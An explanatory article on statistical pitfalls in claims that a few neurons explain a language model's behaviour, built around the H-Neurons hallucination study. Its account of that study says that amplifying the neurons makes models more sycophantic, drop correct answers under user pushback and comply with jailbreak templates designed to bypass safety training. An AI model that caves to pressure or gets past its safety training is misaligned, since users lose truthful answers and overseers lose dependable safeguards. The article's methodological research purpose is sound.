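# Statistical pitfalls in claims that a few neurons explain a behavior

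## What does it mean to say that a few neurons explain a behavior?

A large language model is a neural network, a program that computes its output through layers of small numerical units called neurons. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, often report that a few neurons detect or control something the whole model does, such as refusing a harmful request or recalling a fact. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) reported a similar result for hallucination, where a model gives a plausible but false answer. In six widely used models, it found that fewer than 0.1% of the neurons, which it named "hallucination-associated neurons" or H-neurons, are enough to predict whether an answer is a hallucination. It also found that turning these neurons up generally makes the models more inclined to accept false premises, mistaken objections and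 harmful instructions.

The claim that these neurons explain hallucination could mean at least six different things, and an experiment that settles one of them may not settle the others. Telling them apart requires knowing what a neuron in a language model is and how people find interesting ones.

### What a neuron does

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a long vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds something to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. The model uses the final total to compute probabilities for the next token.

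Within a layer of a language model, attention heads move information between token positions. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), or feed-forward block, processes each position separately, and people usually call its hidden units the model's neurons.

In recent models each of these neurons has three weight vectors, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe. Two of them, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$, measure how strongly certain directions are present in the incoming residual stream $x$. The neuron combines the two measurements into a single number, its activation:

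$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

Swish is a smooth nonlinear function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps very negative ones to nearly zero. The neuron then adds $a \, w_{\text{out}}$, its activation times its output vector, to the residual stream. The MLP's output is the sum of all its neurons' contributions.

Since $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$ can have either sign, so can the activation, and the same neuron may add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. A large activation can have little effect if the output vector is short or other neurons cancel it. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, about 459,000 in all.

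A single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input, a property called polysemanticity. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by spreading each concept over many neurons, which works as long as each concept is rarely active. Researchers try to undo the spreading with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to reconstruct the model's activations from a wide layer of units, only a few of which may be active at once. Each of these units is a feature, and it usually corresponds to a direction across many neurons rather than to a single neuron.

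A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a label (say, "this answer is false") from a model's activations. In ablation, researchers replace a neuron's activation with zero, its average, or its value on another input, then run the rest of the model to see what changes. If they scale the activation or add to it to push the behavior in some direction, they usually call it steering.

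### From activations to a named neuron

Studies of this kind differ in detail, but most go through roughly the same steps.

1. Collect inputs on which the model does and does not show the behavior, run the model on them, and record every neuron's activation.
2. Give every neuron a score. This might be the difference in its average activation between the two groups of inputs, or its weight in a probe. It might also be an attribution score, such as the activation multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to it, which estimates how much the output would change without that neuron.
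3. Rank the neurons and keep the best few.
4. Check whether the chosen neurons predict the behavior on new inputs, ideally against some other set of neurons.
5. Intervene on the chosen neurons and see whether the behavior changes.
6. Name them, either after the label that guided the search or after whatever the most strongly activating inputs seem to have in common.

Earlier reports of "skill neurons", "safety neurons" and "knowledge neurons" make similar claims. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) describes the shared pattern, in which a small fraction of MLP neurons detects a behavior, controls it under intervention, and already exists after pre-training, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

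### Six claims that are easy to run together

Detection is the most modest of these claims. It holds if the neurons' activations predict the behavior on inputs that weren't used to choose the neurons, and do so clearly better than the activations of comparable neurons. This may be enough for a monitor that only needs to flag the behavior. Sharkey and colleagues accept that a signal that is merely correlated with the behavior can be acceptable if the correlation also holds on the test data.

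A network can encode information that has no influence on its output, so finding the information doesn't show that the model uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined a vision transformer that counts objects. In its final layers, a probe could read the count accurately from the image patches that contained objects, but those patches no longer had any causal influence on the model's answer. In the middle layers, the patches did drive the answer, although the probe could recover the count only weakly. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 14B, a concept's parent category was often decodable from the activations, but the directions that revealed it only weakly affected the model's predictions. In 2021, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts, Elazar and colleagues removed the information that probes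 had identified and found that a probe's accuracy need not track how much the task depends on that information. Showing that a model uses information therefore requires an intervention, however high the predictive accuracy.

Necessity means that the behavior is lost when the neurons are removed, and sufficiency that it survives when only these neurons are kept in a stated part of the network. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, turn both into numbers. Take a group of neurons $C$ inside a set of layers $S$, and let $p$ be the model's normal next-token probabilities on some prompt. Then

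$$\mathrm{Nec} = D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p^{-C}), \quad \mathrm{Suff} = D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p^{C|S}), \quad \mathrm{LayerNec} = D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p^{-S})$$

where $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another and equals zero when they agree. For $p^{-C}$ the researchers set the group's activations to zero. For $p^{C|S}$ they zero all the other MLP neurons in those layers, and for $p^{-S}$ they zero the group as well. (In both cases they spare a few neurons that rank as important on a large share of all prompts.) They call a group necessary and sufficient on a prompt if $\mathrm{Nec}$ and $\mathrm{LayerNec}$ are at least 0.7 and $\mathrm{Suff}$ is at most 0.2. $\mathrm{LayerNec}$ is there to rule out an empty success: if wiping out those MLPs hardly changes the output, then any group of neurons would look sufficient, including no neurons at all.

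Sufficiency in this sense is always relative to the rest of the model, since attention and the other layers keep running. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports both tests. Within the late-layer MLPs, keeping roughly 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer came close to restoring the full model's performance on addition and subtraction. Knocking out only the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while knocking out an equally large random set had little effect.

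People also use "sufficient" in a weaker sense. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a component is sufficient for verb agreement if editing its activations has about the same effect as changing the subject of the sentence from singular to plural. Neurons that pass this test can change the output, but they may not be enough to produce the behavior by themselves. The meaning of necessity is disputed too. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues hold that an ablation shows only the average effect of that particular edit over the tested prompts. Strict necessity concerns what would have happened on a given prompt without the neurons, and they argue that a claim about this must also specify what stays fixed. Most papers use the looser sense, which is a reasonable convention as long as readers know about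 it.

A specific intervention changes the target behavior and leaves other behaviors unchanged. Showing specificity requires testing other tasks, since a crude enough edit will damage everything. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, measures specificity as the damage to the target task minus the worst damage to any other task. Specificity can also change while necessity stays the same. For neuron groups chosen with one attribution method, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports a necessity of 0.49 whether the ablation used zeros or averages, but a specificity gap of 29.4 points with zeros and 36.1 with averages.

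Quirke's main example concerns attention heads, but it shows that a component can pass several of these tests without doing what it seems to do. Ablating five heads in a Qwen model cut the log-probability of correct answers to clock-time arithmetic by 1.875, against at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt. The selected heads' activations also carried readable information about the task, and restoring the leading head's normal activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from its removal. Quirke then moved that head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but an activation from a prompt with the same computation raised it by 1.338, so the moved activation had transferred broad context rather than the instruction "add".

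Uniqueness is the hardest of the six to establish. It says that no other group of neurons would have done as well, so the evidence has to be about neurons outside the chosen set: repeated searches on fresh samples, tests of close correlates, rival groups of the same size. Cavus and colleagues draw the line between detection claims and localization claims here, a localization claim being that these neurons produce the behavior and others do not equally do so. (Their own retest of the H-neurons went better for detection than for localization.)

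Writers often substitute one of these claims for another. Joshi and colleagues had a language model classify 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers by what the method could establish and by what the wording asserted. In 53.5% of them, the wording could be read as a stronger causal claim than the method supported. The figure falls to 47% if conventional phrases like "the circuit" are not counted as overclaims. They warn against treating this as evidence that the findings are wrong. But a verb like "encodes" or "controls" in an abstract is a poor guide to which test the researchers ran.

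### The hallucination neurons

Gao and colleagues started with TriviaQA, a public set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions where all ten were right or all ten were wrong, leaving out refusals such as "I don't know". This gave them 1,000 reliably correct and 1,000 reliably false responses. OpenAI's GPT-4o then marked the tokens in each response that held the answer, so that filler like "The answer is" would not weaken the signal.

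They scored neurons by contribution, since a raw activation can be large and inconsequential. Their score, CETT, comes from earlier work. For neuron $j$ at token $t$ it is the length of what the neuron adds, divided by the length of the whole MLP output $h_t$ in that layer:

$$\mathrm{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert a_{j,t}\, w_{\text{out},j} \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert}$$

The formula uses only vector lengths, so a neuron that subtracts its output vector scores the same as one that adds it. For each response, they averaged each neuron's score over the answer tokens and, separately, over the remaining tokens. They labeled the answer-token averages from false responses 1 and all other averages 0. (The printed label formula swaps true and false responses, but the surrounding text is clear.) Labeling the remaining tokens 0 is meant to exclude neurons that are active throughout a false response, because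 the aim is to find neurons that are active at the false words.

The researchers selected the neurons with a logistic regression over all neurons. It predicts a hallucination with probability $\sigma(\theta \cdot \mathbf{x})$, where $\mathbf{x}$ lists the neurons' scores, $\theta$ lists their weights, and $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the prediction error plus an L1 penalty, $\lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$, which drives most of the weights to exactly zero. The H-neurons are those with positive weights, though one passage of the paper counts all neurons with non-zero weights. The researchers chose $\lambda$ to maximize the sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out data and the model's TriviaQA performance with the chosen neurons suppressed, so the criterion already favors sets of neurons whose suppression does little harm.

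For the test, they drew one response per question and added three harder sources: NQ-Open (general questions), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and a set of questions about things that do not exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". As a baseline, they trained a classifier on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. These are the accuracies in percent for three of the six models, with the baseline's accuracies in parentheses.

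| Model | Share of neurons | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.035% | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.018% | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002% | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |

On the three sets of real questions, the H-neurons beat random neurons in all six models, by 7 to 20 points. Llama-3.1-8B has only about nine H-neurons. They were chosen using trivia questions but still distinguished true from false biomedical answers 66% of the time, which is a striking result for a detection claim. On questions about invented entities, however, the same neurons did worse than random ones, the only case of this among the 24 combinations of model and question set in the full results.

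To get from prediction to causation, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of the H-neurons by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model ran. A factor of 0 silences them, 1 changes nothing and 3 triples them. One neuron contributes so little to $h_t$ that its CETT score grows almost in proportion to the factor. They then measured how often the model gave in on four benchmarks:

- FalseQA, where it gives in by answering a question with a false premise (about the feathers of cats, for example).
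- FaithEval, where it adopts false information planted in the prompt.
- A sycophancy test, where it drops a correct answer after the user replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- A jailbreak test, where it produces harmful content for one of 390 forbidden questions wrapped in a template designed to get past its safety training.

Compliance generally rose with the factor on all four tests. The average slope was about 3.03 in the three smaller models and 2.40 in the three larger ones. On the sycophancy test, however, compliance in Gemma-3-4B rose at first and then fell as the factor grew. Gao and colleagues suspect that strong amplification pushes the activations outside the model's normal range.

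They interpret the neurons as representing something broader than factual error, which they call over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the request even when that compromises truth, safety or integrity. On this reading, a model that invents an answer is giving the user what the user seemed to ask for, much as it does when it gives in to a mistaken objection. They conclude that H-neurons "causally control over-compliance behavior". In the terms above, that is a claim about use, and the scaling experiments are the right kind of evidence for it. The study does not test sufficiency or uniqueness, because it includes no keep-only test and no search for other sets of neurons that might work equally well.

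In the last part of the study, Gao and colleagues investigated where the neurons come from. They applied the classifiers, unchanged, to the base versions of the six models, which have been through pre-training but not the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random hallucination above a random correct answer, where 0.5 is guessing. AUROC was well above 0.5 for all six models and exceeded 0.86 for the two Mistral models on TriviaQA. In most of the models, the weights of the H-neurons had also changed less than average during the later training. Gao and colleagues take these results to mean that the neurons arise in pre-training, which rewards fluent continuations whether or not they are true. They caution that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is insufficient for effective control, because a method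 that reduces hallucination also has to leave the model useful.

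## How many neurons look important by chance?

The search for H-neurons scored every neuron in a model and kept a few. Gemma 3 4B, one of the six models, has 34 layers of 10,240 MLP neurons, or 348,160 in all. A search of that size will find neurons that look important even if no neuron has anything to do with the behavior.

Suppose a researcher tests each neuron for a difference in activation between true and false answers. Each test yields a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the neuron and the label were unrelated. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. If no neuron is related to the label, each still has a 5% chance of passing, so the expected number of false positives among the model's 348,160 neurons is 348,160 × 0.05, or about 17,400. That is about 500 times the number of H-neurons that Gao and colleagues found in this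 model.

### Correcting for the number of tests

The strictest remedy limits the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false positive among all the tests. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. For Gemma 3 4B, a neuron counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05 / 348,160, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷.

A researcher who wants a list of candidates may tolerate a few wrong entries. In that case it makes more sense to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among everything on the list. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For $m$ tests and a target rate $q$, it works like this:

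1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)}, \dots, p_{(m)}$.
2. Compare the $k$-th smallest with its own limit, $kq/m$.
3. Find the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \le kq/m$.
4. Accept the first $k$ neurons, including any that missed their own limit along the way.

To see why this works, suppose the 1,000th smallest p-value is 0.00014. If no neuron mattered, we would expect about 49 of the 348,160 to have a p-value that small. Since 1,000 do, roughly 5% of them are probably flukes, so the procedure accepts all 1,000 at $q = 0.05$.

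Correlations between neurons affect the two corrections differently. Bonferroni stays valid under any correlation, because the chance that at least one of several things happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances, but it can become stricter than necessary. If the 348,160 neurons were 1,000 groups of identical copies, a threshold of 0.05 / 1,000 would be enough, and Bonferroni would be about 348 times too strict. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for certain kinds of positive correlation. A version that holds under any correlation divides $q$ by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, which is about 13 here. Both guarantees apply to the average over many repetitions of a study, not to each study. Correlated neurons tend to pass or fail together, so one study may have no false positives while another has many.

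Both corrections also test each neuron by itself, so a neuron can pass merely because it follows another one. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a method called knockoffs that asks whether a unit adds anything to the rest. It gives every unit a decoy with the same pattern of correlations, constructed without looking at the labels. A single probe then receives all the units and all the decoys, and each unit gets the score

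$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the probe's weight on the unit and $\tilde\beta_j$ its weight on the decoy. A useless unit is as likely to lose to its decoy as to beat it, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are flukes.

Enkhbayar applied this method to 512 highly active sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 movie-review sentences labeled positive or negative. With a target rate of 10%, 129 features passed. Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry information about sentiment and the rest do not, but failing the test doesn't show that a feature carries no such information. The guarantee is also only approximate here, because the decoys come from a bell-shaped distribution and some real features don't follow one. For example, the feature with the third-highest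 score was inactive on about 95% of the inputs.

### The best of 348,160 noise neurons

Papers usually report the best neurons rather than thousands that barely passed a test, so it helps to know how good the best neuron would look if none were related to the behavior.

Over $n$ examples, the correlation between a noise neuron and the label varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Let $p_z$ be the chance that one such correlation lands more than $z$ standard deviations from zero. If the neurons are independent, all $m$ of them stay within that range with probability $(1 - p_z)^m$. Setting this to one half gives the median of the largest correlation:

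$$p_z \approx \frac{\ln 2}{m} \approx 2.0 \times 10^{-6}, \qquad z \approx 4.75, \qquad |r|_{\max} \approx \frac{4.75}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A limit formula in *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) also leads to 4.75. The best noise neuron therefore reaches a correlation of about 0.27 with 300 examples and 0.11 with 2,000. The table also lists the correlations needed to pass each threshold, and the AUROC the best noise neuron would have if activations were normally distributed and the two classes were the same size.

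| Examples | Needed for p < 0.05 | Best noise neuron (median) | Its AUROC | Needed for Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.113 | 0.270 | 0.65 | 0.298 |
| 2,000 | 0.044 | 0.106 | 0.56 | 0.117 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.048 | 0.53 | 0.053 |

With 300 examples, then, an AUROC of 0.65 for the best neuron in the model is what one should expect from nothing at all.

Combining several neurons makes the problem worse. Fan and colleagues show that for independent noise variables, the squared correlation of the best few combined is roughly the sum of their individual squared correlations. By this rule, the ten best noise neurons in Gemma 3 4B would together reach a correlation of about 0.31 with the labels of 2,000 examples, enough to classify about 63% of those same examples correctly. In a real genetics dataset that Fan and colleagues discuss, a sparse regression chose 25 of 47,292 gene measurements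 from 90 people, and its refitted predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the target. They ask whether this "remarkable fit" is any better than chance. With so few people, even the best single noise gene would typically reach about 0.44.

Violating the independence assumption may matter little. When Fan and colleagues simulated 1,000 variables and made half of them strongly correlated, the largest chance correlations did not change much. For real data, they recommend keeping the measurements, replacing the target with random noise many times, and recording the best fit each time. Shuffling the labels and rerunning the entire neuron search serves much the same purpose, and also accounts for correlations among the neurons.

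All these figures describe the examples used to choose the neurons. On new examples, noise neurons predict no better than guessing. The nine or so H-neurons in Llama-3.1-8B reached 70% on freshly sampled trivia answers, so chance alone can't explain their detection results. Some of the nine may still be useless, because a probe can do well on new data even if a few of its neurons contribute nothing.

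### A dead salmon and an untrained network

Brain imaging researchers faced this problem earlier. A functional MRI scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, often about 130,000, and researchers test each one for a response. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon while showing it 15 photographs of people in social situations and asking it to determine what emotion each person was feeling.

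At an uncorrected threshold of p < 0.001, 16 of 8,064 voxels responded significantly to the photographs, and several of them formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. If the voxels were independent and the test exact, about eight would be expected by chance. But Bennett and colleagues had smoothed the images, which makes neighboring voxels share noise, so false positives tend to cluster. When they controlled either the false discovery rate or the family-wise error rate, no voxels remained significant, even at a lenient level of 0.25. They complain in their poster that investigators often ignore such corrections. In Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, Bennett says more mildly that a "minority of researchers" report uncorrected statistics.

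*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, an early transformer language model. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb movie reviews through an untrained copy with random weights. In each layer, they averaged the activations over each sentence and extracted principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. They then tested each component for correlation with the review's sentiment, and components in various layers were significant at p < 0.05. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, to mirror the salmon study, and they do not expect these correlations to remain significant after correction.

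Probes trained on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than guessing in cross-validation, which tests each probe on examples it was not trained on. A random network still passes along much of the information about which words are in the sentence, and words like "awful" reveal the sentiment. Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't address this problem, because the probe can find real information that the network never learned to compute.

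The researchers' answer is to compare the trained model with many untrained ones. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the probe's accuracy on the trained model and $T^{(b)}$ its accuracy on the $b$-th of $B$ random copies, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

With 1,000 sentences and 100 random copies, every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers significantly outperformed the copies. The test can also confirm a finding, as in the small model Pythia-160m, where the final layers encoded the locations of places significantly better than copies that kept the trained word embeddings but had random layers above them.

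### Comparisons that nobody counts

Dividing by 348,160 corrects only for the number of neurons. A researcher may also try several layers, token positions, activation thresholds, scaling factors, prompts and measures of success, and then report the combination that worked. Three token positions, four thresholds, five scaling factors and two metrics make 120 versions of one experiment. If the versions were independent and there were no effect, the chance that at least one would reach p < 0.05 would be 99.8%. In practice the versions overlap a good deal, so the chance is lower but still far above 5%.

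Gao and colleagues made several such choices in the H-neuron study, including the penalty strength, token positions and scaling factors. But they showed the scaling results for every model and benchmark, even where compliance fell. This is more convincing than one well-chosen curve because readers can see how often the pattern fails.

Researchers who browse neurons and follow up on whatever looks interesting can't fix the number of comparisons in advance, because each result suggests the next test. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in searches for behavior patterns in generative models. Its method, DISCO, builds on e-processes, which track evidence as it accumulates and remain valid even if the researcher decides when to stop after seeing the results. Under mild conditions, DISCO controls the false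 discovery rate even when the number of hypotheses depends on the data.

### Fewer independent examples than it seems

Every calculation so far depends on $n$, the number of independent examples, and $n$ is easy to overstate. Tokens from one document share a topic and a style, and ten answers to one question share the question. Counting them as independent is called pseudo-replication. It makes p-values too small, so chance correlations look more significant than they are.

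Suppose a researcher samples ten answers to each of 200 questions. If the ten answers are nearly identical, the 2,000 answers contain about as much information as 200. The best noise neuron would then reach a correlation of about 0.33, though someone who believed in 2,000 independent examples would expect 0.11. For partial dependence, a standard approximation is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (g - 1)\rho}$$

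where $g$ is the number of observations in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between two observations from the same group.

Language-model data can have very large groups. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, studied the final MLP of GPT-2 Small using 512,000 tokens in 500 sequences of 1,024. If $\rho$ were only 0.05, those tokens would be equivalent to fewer than 10,000 independent ones. To account for this, Balogh bootstrapped whole sequences, repeatedly redrawing 500 with replacement and recalculating the result to see how much it varied. Balogh also applied a Bonferroni correction over the layer's 3,072 neurons when testing which kinds of token each responds to.

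In their retest of the H-neurons, Cavus and colleagues reported that silencing seven selected neurons in MedGemma 4B, a medical relative of Gemma, lowered accuracy on BioASQ from 48.6% to 47.7% (p = 0.026). They describe 500 questions per condition and five random seeds. In 500 questions, a shift of 0.9 points is a net change of four or five answers. Even if exactly five answers changed and all went the same way, an exact test would give p = 0.06. The reported value suggests that they pooled the answers from all five seeds. If the seeds reused the same questions, the 2,500 answers were not independent, and the evidence for this effect is weaker than the p-value implies.

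### One striking neuron is easy to find

Interventions, in which the researcher changes a neuron and watches what happens, have the same problem, even though they seem safer. Someone who tries enough neurons will find a remarkable one. The Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* tested each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, by pushing it up and then down and asking the model "Who are you?" each time. Of the 884,736 replies, 34,220 (3.9%) claimed to come from someone or something other than an AI. For example, the model said it was a smallpox virus when neuron 271 of layer 7 was pushed up.

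Seen alone, that neuron might look like the source of a strange hidden identity. At the base rate, someone who tries 20 random pushes has about a 55% chance of getting at least one such persona. The pushes are also large, adding the neuron's output vector to the residual stream at up to 1.25 times the stream's typical length. When a reply was incoherent, the push was retried at up to three weaker settings and the strongest coherent reply was kept, so the library required 1,891,603 replies in total.

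Most of these personas are not statistical flukes. The library's makers reran 580 clear cases in three batch layouts (different groupings of the prompts processed together), and 536 reproduced, so a multiple-comparison correction wouldn't remove them. The library adds the base rate needed to tell whether one neuron's effect is unusual.

The makers list several limits. They used only one prompt, and a neuron may act differently on others. Under strong pushes, about a third of replies change when only the batch changes. Another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, assigned the categories, and no human has checked them. The site also shortens some replies. So the 3.9% is a rough figure for one question and one way of pushing neurons, and the base rate for another behavior could be much higher or lower.

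### Significant and small

A p-value depends on both the size of an effect and the amount of data. With 10,000 examples, a neuron whose correlation with the label is 0.02 passes the uncorrected test, although it would be nearly useless as a detector. In the same retest, Cavus and colleagues found that silencing nine H-neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 2.4 percentage points, with p < 0.001. They call the effects modest. Gao and colleagues also report p < 0.001 for their finding that later training changed the H-neurons less than other neurons in the Gemma and Llama models. They report only that the average rank exceeded 0.58, on a scale where 0.5 means no difference.

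The p-value also depends on the null model. Cavus and colleagues chose ten neurons on TriviaQA and four on NQ-Open, found one neuron in both sets, and report p = 0.0001 for this overlap. Two sets drawn at random from 348,160 neurons would almost never overlap, so a single shared neuron is enough to produce a very small p-value.

Neurons that look prominent can also have little effect on a model's predictions. Balogh found that five neurons accounted for 54% of the output length of a 20-neuron group on the tokens where the group was active. Silencing them worsened perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.2%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.1% to 0.4%, so the effect is almost certainly real but tiny.

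Significance in a detection test is even weaker evidence of what an intervention will do. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selected features with a Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and then ablated them. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", 39 features passed. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They acknowledge that they picked this example afterwards, but their broader results are consistent with it. On held-out prompts, features chosen by estimated intervention effect had larger average ablation effects than features chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe weights.

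Strict correction can also make an effect look confined to a few neurons when weaker effects are more widespread. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) describe in *Go Figure* how brain-imaging papers have traditionally hidden every region below the significance threshold. In one of their examples, this leaves a single active region on the right side of the brain, but showing the weaker results faintly reveals that much of the activity is on both sides. They recommend highlighting the results that passed the threshold while still showing the rest, along with the estimated effect sizes.

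The same thing could easily happen with neurons. Suppose 1,000 neurons in Gemma 3 4B each have a true correlation of 0.08 with hallucination, and a researcher tests all 348,160 neurons on 2,000 examples. If the noise is independent across neurons, Bonferroni would detect about 46 of the 1,000. Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% would detect about 310, along with about 16 false positives. A paper using Bonferroni could truthfully report that 0.013% of the neurons are significantly associated with hallucination, while omitting more than 950 equally relevant neurons.

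## Did the method find the behavior or the dataset?

After selecting neurons, the researcher measures how well they predict the behavior. This score can be much too high, even if the researcher corrected for the number of neurons searched, because the neurons may have been tested on the same data used to select them or on data that overlaps with it. Even on fresh data, the label may correlate with something else, such as the length of the answer, and the neurons may detect that instead.

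### Testing the winners on the data that chose them

Suppose a researcher records 348,160 neurons, as many as in Gemma 3 4B, during ten answers, some true and some false. If the neurons switch on and off at random like coin flips, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being on for exactly the false answers, so about 340 will match the labels perfectly. If the researcher picks one of these and tests it on the same ten answers, its accuracy will be 100%. On ten new answers it will get about five right, and most likely none of the 340 will be perfect again. The first ten answers, which the researcher used to choose the neuron, are the discovery data, and the new ones are the confirmation data.

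Measuring an effect on the data that suggested it is called circular analysis, or double dipping. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, by Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, uses brain scans to show that it can go unnoticed in a procedure that looks careful. Volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scans to choose voxels that differed between conditions, and only afterwards split the scans into training and test sets. They then decoded both the task and the kind of object with over 90% accuracy.

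Random numbers put through the same steps gave equivalent results. When the researchers chose the voxels independently of the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy at decoding the task also fell to chance, but the kind of object could still be decoded with about 75% accuracy. The circular analysis had not distinguished the real finding from the false one.

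Double dipping can also distort an effect that exists. In a simulation by the same group, a brain region responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. The researchers chose voxels by the difference between A and D, then tested the chosen voxels for a difference between A and B. The region had no such difference, but the test was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 runs. In the same way, someone who chooses neurons for their response to false trivia answers could easily conclude, wrongly, that those neurons respond less to other falsehoods.

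*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a subtler case with biological neurons. Researchers find no overall change in a population after a manipulation, so they group the neurons by baseline activity, and those that started low appear to become more active. Some of them were low only by chance and would have risen without the manipulation.

These errors were common in brain imaging. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one circular analysis in 42% of the 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, though they don't think all of those papers' main claims are wrong. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) noticed that many published correlations between brain activity and personality were above roughly 0.75, the most they thought such noisy measurements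 should allow. In 28 of the 53 papers whose authors answered their questions, the researchers had selected voxels for their correlation with a trait and then reported the correlation from the same data.

To show how little a strong average correlation means when the items were selected for being correlated, Vul and colleagues compared the temperature on an Alaskan island with 3,315 financial instruments in New York over ten trading days. Among the instruments whose correlation with the temperature passed a threshold they chose, the average was −0.87.

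One remedy is to choose the neurons with one half of the data and measure their effect with the other. This is usually easy with a language model, because it can always answer more questions. The same applies to interventions. If a researcher picks a scaling factor because it worked well on 200 prompts, they need other prompts to measure how well it works.

### When the test set isn't new

Testing on held-out answers doesn't help if they are near copies of the training answers. Take again ten answers to each of 200 questions, and suppose the ten answers to each question are either all right or all wrong. A researcher randomly assigns 80% of the 2,000 answers to the training set. For a given test answer, the chance that the other nine answers to the same question are all in the test set too is about $0.2^9$, or one in two million. So practically every test question also appears in training,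 with the same label.

A probe could then score close to 100% by recognizing the questions. Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that in a space of 100 dimensions, a linear boundary can always separate 100 data points perfectly. Here there are 348,160 dimensions and 200 questions, so the probe has more than enough dimensions to memorize each question's label. If the researcher instead splits the data by question, with 160 in training and 40 in the test set, the memorized labels don't help and the same probe drops to about 50%.

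Two different questions may still overlap because they are paraphrases, concern the same obscure composer, or come from one template ("Who wrote ...?"). Each stricter split removes one kind of overlap but leaves others.

| Unit of the split | New in the test set | Often still shared with training |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | The sampled wording | Question, entity, template |
| Question with its paraphrases | The question | Entity, template |
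| Entity | The person or thing asked about | Template, answer format |
| Dataset | The source of the questions | Answer format, labeling method |

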